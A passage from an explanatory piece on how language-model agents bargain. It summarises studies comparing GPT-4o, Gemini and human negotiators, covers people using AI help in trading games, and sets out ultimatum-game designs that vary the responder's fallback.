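People tended to offer equal numbers of chips, as in the first trade. The two language models made more concessions. Their offers often created little or no gain, and sometimes they offered as many as five chips for one. Other players accepted most of these offers. The conventional program estimated the other players' values from their earlier decisions and asked for as much as it predicted they would give. Other players rejected many of its proposals, but it still achieved the largest total gains.

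GPT-4o groups gained about as much in total as groups of people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro groups gained less. Two sets of negotiators can therefore reach similar totals even if their offers differ greatly, and the totals don't show how much each proposer kept.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) later used the same game with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Choose Your Agent*. With carefully designed prompts, groups of AI agents achieved 59.5 per cent of the largest possible total gain, compared with 53.7 per cent for people. Qian and colleagues, using different prompts, had found that the same model failed to make even basic profitable trades. So how an agent bargains can depend heavily on its prompt as well as on the underlying model.

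Zhu and colleagues also gave 243 people access to AI help. In different games, the AI could recommend a move, comment on the player's own plan, or act for the player. When it recommended moves, accepted trades that began with AI help created about 20 per cent more joint gain than those people proposed unaided. In the other two conditions, the difference was about 6 per cent and could have been due to chance. Players chose when to use the AI, so they may have used it when better trades were available.

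Groups whose members could let the AI act for them gained 8.4 percentage points more of the possible total than groups without AI. This difference was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help. Players preferred recommendations, which 44 per cent chose for future games, while 19 per cent chose to let the AI act.

### What these errors are worth to a setter

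If a responder's agent accepts less than its fallback, the setter can get more than the model allows. Suppose the parties are dividing 100 units, the fallback gives the responder 30 and the setter nothing, and the setter knows the smallest offer the agent will accept.

| Smallest offer the agent accepts | Setter keeps | Responder's result compared with its fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 10 worse |
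| 30 | 70 | the same |
| 45 | 55 | 15 better |

The surplus is 70, so in the first row the setter takes all of it plus 10 units that the responder would have had without an agreement. A responder like this would be better off if it couldn't accept offers.

In the last row, the agent's stubbornness benefits the agent only because the setter knows about it. A setter who expected the agent to accept 30 would offer 30, and the agent would refuse. The setter would then get nothing, and the agent would get its fallback of 30 when a deal could have given it more.

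Liang and Xu recommend that companies using weaker models have a program check each contract for profit before the agent accepts it. This stops outright losses, but the program also has to account for the real fallback. In the earlier example, buying a box for $19 would pass the check because it makes the company a profit of $1, but the company could have made $6 by going to the other supplier.

### Changing only the responder's fallback

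None of these studies changes one party's payoff from failed talks while keeping everything else the same. An experiment could do this by having two agents divide 100 units with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The proposer's fallback would be 0, and the responder's would be 10 in half the games and 30 in the rest. Both agents would know these figures and be told to get as many units as possible for themselves.

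| Offer when the responder's fallback is 10 | Offer when it is 30 | What the proposer appears to do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | Offers the responder's fallback, as a setter should |
| 55 | 65 | Splits the surplus evenly |
| 50 | 50 | Splits the total evenly and ignores the fallback |
| 10 | 10 | Keeps nearly everything and ignores the fallback |

Ultimatum games with a fallback of zero can't distinguish the first row from the last, or the second from the third. They also can't show whether GPT-5 mini would raise its offer if the responder had a better fallback.

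The responder needs a separate test, because a generous proposer's offers would never show how little the responder would accept. The experimenters could write the offers themselves and include one of 20 units. The responder should accept that offer when its fallback is 10 and refuse it when its fallback is 30. A responder that accepts both times gives up 10 units in the second case, while one that refuses both times is demanding more than its fallback.

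The agents should also swap roles, especially if they run on different models. When Liang and Xu paired the strongest models from different companies, swapping the buyer and seller changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. Without the swap, a researcher could mistake a difference between the models for an advantage of being the proposer.

A final version could replace the 30 units with a quote of equal value from another supplier. If the agent's decisions changed, it would be responding to the description of the fallback as well as to its value.
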